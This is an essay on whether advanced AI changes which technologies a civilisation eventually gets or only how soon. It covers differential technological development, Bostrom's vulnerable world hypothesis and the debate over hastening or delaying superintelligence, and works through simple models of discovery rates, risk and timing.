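AI ability may plateau while a civilisation is still well short of technological maturity. Maturity depends on what the civilisation can do with matter and energy, which AI ability only partly determines. On the day somebody switches on a superintelligence, the world has the same mines, factories and laboratories as the day before. The AI might know how to build much better ones, but the civilisation is not mature until they exist.

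AI could also level off without ever becoming a better scientist than the best humans. Research effort could still grow enormously, because the systems would become cheaper to run. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task could keep falling at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs a billion dollars today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. They add that large groups of such systems, like research institutes, might solve problems that no single member could.

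The idea production function lets us estimate how far more research effort alone could take technology. With β at 3, the value Bloom and colleagues estimate for the whole American economy, today's research effort would take 17 billion years to raise technology to 1,000 times its present level. If AI multiplied that effort by a million and the researchers never duplicated one another's work, it would take about 17,000 years, and technology would reach about 180 times its present level after the first century. If duplication reduced λ to ½, technology would reach only about 18 times its present level in the first century, and reaching 1,000 times would take 17 million years. If an important capability became available only at 1,000 times the present level, AI would greatly shorten the wait for it, but the AI itself would stop improving long before anyone obtained the capability.

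### Speed and reach

AI could make discoveries faster without changing which ones people end up with. In Ord's simple example, if human researchers would bring AI ability to A(t) after t years, a tenfold speed-up would bring it to A(10t) in the same time. People would get a decade of progress every year, but that progress would follow the same curve, including any plateau.

The discovery rate shows the same thing for a single technology, though this calculation isn't Ord's. Let h(t) be the discovery rate without AI, so the chance that nobody ever finds the technology is exp(−∫ h(t) dt). If AI makes everything happen ten times as fast, the discovery rate becomes 10h(10t). Substituting u for 10t gives

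∫ 10h(10t) dt = ∫ h(u) du,

so the chance of never finding the technology does not change. For example, a discovery rate that starts at 2% a year and halves every decade leaves a 75% chance that nobody ever finds the technology. With a tenfold speed-up, the rate starts at 20% a year and halves every year, and the chance is still 75%. If people do find it, they find it ten times as soon. The century of progress in a decade that MacAskill and Moorhouse predict would, by itself, likewise bring discoveries forward without adding to them.

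AI changes the outcome only if it increases the total amount of research, finds things that people could not, or affects whether research continues.

Whether faster research adds to the total amount of research depends on why the discovery rate was falling. If it fell because researchers had tried the promising approaches, working faster would only make them run out of approaches sooner. But suppose it fell because people gradually lost interest, and AI doesn't change how quickly they lose it. If AI makes the remaining researchers ten times as productive, the discovery rate starts at 20% a year instead of 2% and still halves every decade. Its integral over all time rises from 0.29 to 2.9, and the chance that nobody ever finds the technology drops from 75% to about 6%.

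If a civilisation has a fixed stock of energy, running its computers faster only uses up the energy sooner, but making them more efficient lets it do more computation in total. Chips that reached Landauer's limit would do over a million times as many calculations as today's chips with the same energy. Even that would hardly help with a blind search, where there are no clues about which designs might work. If the full 10^32-fold increase in effective computing power went into such a search, the maximum length at which a civilisation could test every possible design would grow by only 106 bits, or about 13 characters of text.

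**Discoveries people could not make.** Suppose exactly one recipe in 10^30 produces some valuable material, and laboratories can test a million recipes a year. After a billion years they would have tested 10^15, and their chance of having found the right one would be one in 10^15. Testing a thousand times as fast would raise this only to one in 10^12. But if AI worked out a theory that ruled out all but ten billion recipes, the laboratories could test the rest in 10,000 years at their original pace. AI would have made an unreachable capability reachable without speeding up the tests. This works only if such a theory exists, and even a superintelligence could not find a shortcut for breaking a cipher that has no weakness.

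**Whether research continues.** Suppose that each year people have a constant chance h of finding a technology and research has a constant chance x of ending for good. The chance that they find the technology before research ends is h/(h + x). If h and x are both 0.1%, that chance is 50%. If AI makes h ten times as large and leaves x the same, it rises to 91%. Speed changes the outcome here because faster researchers get more done before research ends. But if AI also makes x ten times as large, the chance is back to 50%, and if it makes x thirty times as large, the chance falls to 25%.

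Ord thinks AI improving AI would probably speed up the processes that create risks more than those that reduce them, so the last case is a real possibility. AI might also give a world authority the means to enforce a permanent ban.

AI could make the biggest difference to whether all important capabilities are found, as the conjecture claims. If there are a thousand and people have an independent 99.9% chance of finding each, they have only about a 37% chance of finding them all. If AI raised each chance to 99.99%, the chance of finding them all would rise to about 90%. But if even one is beyond the reach of both people and AI, that chance is zero, however quickly AI finds the other 999.

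## If the end state is fixed, do present choices matter?

Some people who think the end state is fixed conclude that everyone should try to reach it sooner. Barnett and colleagues, the founders of Mechanize, make this case in an essay that ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They argue that somebody will inevitably create AI that can do whole jobs, because a worker with a better vacuum cleaner still cleans one room at a time, while a company could send a thousand robots to a thousand rooms. They also expect full automation to be good, so they think people should hasten it.

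### From inevitability to haste

In *The inevitability fetish*, the political theorist Jodi Dean separates three claims that people treat as one when they call AI inevitable: you can't stop it, you shouldn't stop it, and you should build and spread it as fast as you can. The first claim doesn't imply the other two. Nobody can stop death, but doctors postpone it, and hardly anyone concludes that people should die sooner because everybody dies. People still argue about how long doctors should keep postponing death for a patient who is suffering.

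Barnett and colleagues could fairly reply that death is bad and automation is good, but then their argument for haste doesn't depend on inevitability. If a medicine is certain to arrive by train on Friday, a patient would still rather have it on Thursday because it treats the illness, and the certainty of its arrival adds no reason to hurry. Certainty even makes waiting less harmful, since the patient loses only a day and not the medicine.

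The case for hurrying therefore also depends on automation being good and on its being no worse if it comes earlier. The people who hurry must be able to change when it arrives, and they must have nothing more useful to do, such as making automation safer.

*Water Above the Ocean* argues that the Mechanize essay offers no evidence for the first of these premises, only a list of possibilities such as longer lives and less pain. Drago quotes Barnett's estimate, published earlier in 2025, of a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government payments or charity. That may be right, but the value of automation would then depend on political arrangements that the technology doesn't guarantee.

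Drago also argues that nobody needs to recruit for something inevitable, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. Recruiting can still make sense if an event is certain and its date is open. But if engineers can bring the date forward by joining, they can also delay it by declining. Scientists sometimes say that somebody else will make a dangerous discovery if they don't. Bostrom similarly argues that their work would be a waste of time if it had no effect on when the discovery was made.

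### The order of arrival

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002 (Nielsen, 2024, *Notes on Differential Technological Development*). *Differential technological development*, an online introduction, raises the worry that this strategy is futile if people will eventually develop every feasible technology. Bostrom answers that the order of development would still matter, because a defence is most useful if it comes before the danger.

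Suppose people are certain to invent both a weapon that could destroy civilisation and a complete defence against it, unless civilisation ends first. Each year that the weapon exists without the defence, there is a 2% chance that somebody destroys civilisation with it.

| Scenario | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Chance of surviving until both exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Year 10 | Year 30 | 67% |
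| Defence comes ten years sooner | Year 10 | Year 20 | 82% |
| Weapon comes ten years later | Year 20 | Year 30 | 82% |
| Everything happens twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 15 | 82% |
| Defence comes first | Year 30 | Year 10 | 100% |

The end state is the same in every row, but in the default case a third of civilisations never reach it. Delaying the weapon by even one month in that case raises the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, which for eight billion people saves nine million lives on average. Doubling the speed of everything also helps, unless it doubles the yearly risk too.

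Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas. A current example of order mattering is encryption that quantum computers can't break. Cryptographers are trying to get it into use before anyone builds a quantum computer powerful enough to break the older ciphers. They need to finish well before then, because a spy can record messages now and decrypt them later.

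It isn't always clear which technologies are protective. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked out how surfaces reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to design a stealth bomber. Defences can also encourage aggression. *Beyond defensive technology* gives the example of a country that starts more wars because it has better bunkers.

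People also cannot always choose the order in which technologies arrive. A laboratory usually needs a sample of a virus, or at least its genetic sequence, before it can make a vaccine. Slowing a dangerous technology is also harder than speeding up a protective one, because everyone who could build the dangerous one has to hold back. If twenty laboratories each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a weapon is safe to develop, there is a 64% chance that at least one develops it. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps protective technologies, since a single willing funder can be enough.

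Drago notes that Mechanize is itself practising a kind of differential development by trying to automate jobs before others can build competitive tools for human workers. Drago thinks such tools need to come soon, while ordinary people still earn enough to be valuable customers. If full automation comes first, the market for them could disappear.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and they cannot un-invent a technology.

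Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point obtain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes. The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, he means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

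The Technological Completion Conjecture makes the urn more dangerous. If one important invention in a thousand is black, a civilisation that makes a hundred of them has a 90% chance of avoiding a black ball, but one that makes all of them is certain to draw one. So if any important capability is a black ball, the conjecture implies that people will draw it unless research stops first, and their survival then depends on having changed how they govern themselves. The conjecture doesn't imply that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom considers that an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that there is none.

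The easily made nuclear bomb from Bostrom's thought experiment about Szilard would be a black ball because anyone could use it. Other black balls could be disastrous even without fanatics. A new weapon might give such an advantage to whichever state struck first that two frightened governments would each have a reason to attack. A product might tempt billions of people to do a little harm each, as in a much worse version of global warming. An experiment might also cause an unexpected accident. In the 1954 Castle Bravo test, American scientists predicted that a hydrogen bomb would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute to the explosion.

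The remedies could be dangerous too. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what it might take to stop every small group from using an easily made weapon. Everyone would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would monitor the recordings for suspicious behaviour. At his illustrative price of $140 per person a year, covering eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion a year. Bostrom admits that the system would make tyranny easier. It also wouldn't stop a government that had good reason to strike first. Preventing that would take much stronger global governance.

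Bostrom says that a general defence against black balls of this kind would require worldwide surveillance. He calls this only one reason in favour of surveillance, and leaves open whether it would be desirable once people have weighed everything else. But in the discussion of the critical essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, its author says that Bostrom explicitly advocates worldwide surveillance if the urn contains such balls.

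The urn is also misleading in some ways. A ball's colour can depend on what people have already drawn, since a good vaccine could turn a black ball grey. Bostrom suggests adding textures that give clues to the colours, and strings that pull out several balls together. Without such clues, nobody could practise differential development, because nobody could predict a ball's colour before drawing it. And if no defence is possible, getting the order right can only delay disaster. At a 2% yearly risk, the chance of lasting 200 years after the weapon arrives is less than 2%.

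### The cost of waiting

Delaying a technology can also lead to deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might bring cures for disease and ageing. If it could prevent all these deaths, each month of delay would mean about five million more deaths. That is not far from the nine million lives saved by delaying the weapon for a month in the earlier example, so neither side can treat the other's losses as negligible.

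Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. Refusing is not safe, because without the operation the patient will die anyway. In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the chance that it kills everyone is x, launching it immediately raises life expectancy when

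(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching. If superintelligence is inevitable, never launching isn't an option, and the choice is between launching sooner and launching later. Bostrom's other models compare those two options. They treat a life expectancy of 40 years as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a simplified version, another year of safety research is therefore worthwhile if it improves the chance of success by more than 2.5%.

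Suppose the risk starts at 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The first year raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, a relative gain of 10%, so waiting is worthwhile. It remains worthwhile for about nine years, until the risk has fallen to roughly 20%. If research removed half the remaining risk each year, four years would be enough. If it removed only a hundredth, launching immediately would be better because waiting would reduce the risk so little.

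The 2.5% figure probably overstates the harm of waiting, at least at first. At 170,000 deaths a day, only about 0.8% of the world's people die each year. If that rate stayed constant, the nine-year wait would become about eighteen years. The right answer is somewhere in between, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the best course is often to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the real system. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

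These models count only the interests of people alive today. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he would not endorse that standpoint all things considered. Counting future generations changes the result. If civilisation could last a billion years, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point would be worth as much as ten million years of its existence, far longer than any plausible delay. Barnett (2026) rejects this reasoning in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* and defends acceleration for its benefits to the billions of people now living. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who at 58 has more to gain from faster medicine than most people, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in *Full speed ahead*.

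Waiting would do much less harm if people could get the medical benefits another way. Bostrom imagines a case where we are confident that age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. A 50-year delay would then carry about the same risk of death as a delay of less than ten years does now. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, doubt that medicine can advance so far on its own. They think the main obstacle is that the world economy is too small to support radically new treatments, so they want to automate the whole economy.

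### What each side must believe

*The standard case for delaying AI appears to rest on non-utilitarian assumptions* sets out the argument for delay in steps: delay gives people time to develop safeguards, the safeguards make a catastrophe less likely, and that reduction in risk matters more than the benefits people lose by waiting. If governments and companies wasted the time, the argument would fail at the first step, and people would die because of the delay without any gain in safety.

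| | Case for haste | Case for delay |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | A year of waiting costs more than it gains in safety | People will use the extra time to reduce the risk |
| Reversibility | People can correct early mistakes, or waiting would not prevent them | Some mistakes are permanent, and a late start is not |
| Control | If careful developers slow down, careless ones will take their place | Enough developers can slow down together |

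A civilisation can end a pause but can't undo its own extinction, which seems to favour delay. But people who die during a pause can't be brought back, and a pause could last so long that it became permanent stagnation. Both sides also have difficulty with the question of whether anyone can control the pace of AI. Supporters of haste are sometimes inconsistent, saying that nobody can slow AI down while working to speed it up. Supporters of delay have to explain how to restrain the least cautious developer, which is much harder than restraining themselves.

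People also have choices to make after a technology arrives. As Bostrom says of the completion conjecture, having a capability doesn't settle whether or how anyone uses it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, but nobody has used one in war since 1945. In the 1960s the United States began fitting its bombs with locks that open only with a code, which changed who could set off a bomb without changing what it could do. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to all zeros.
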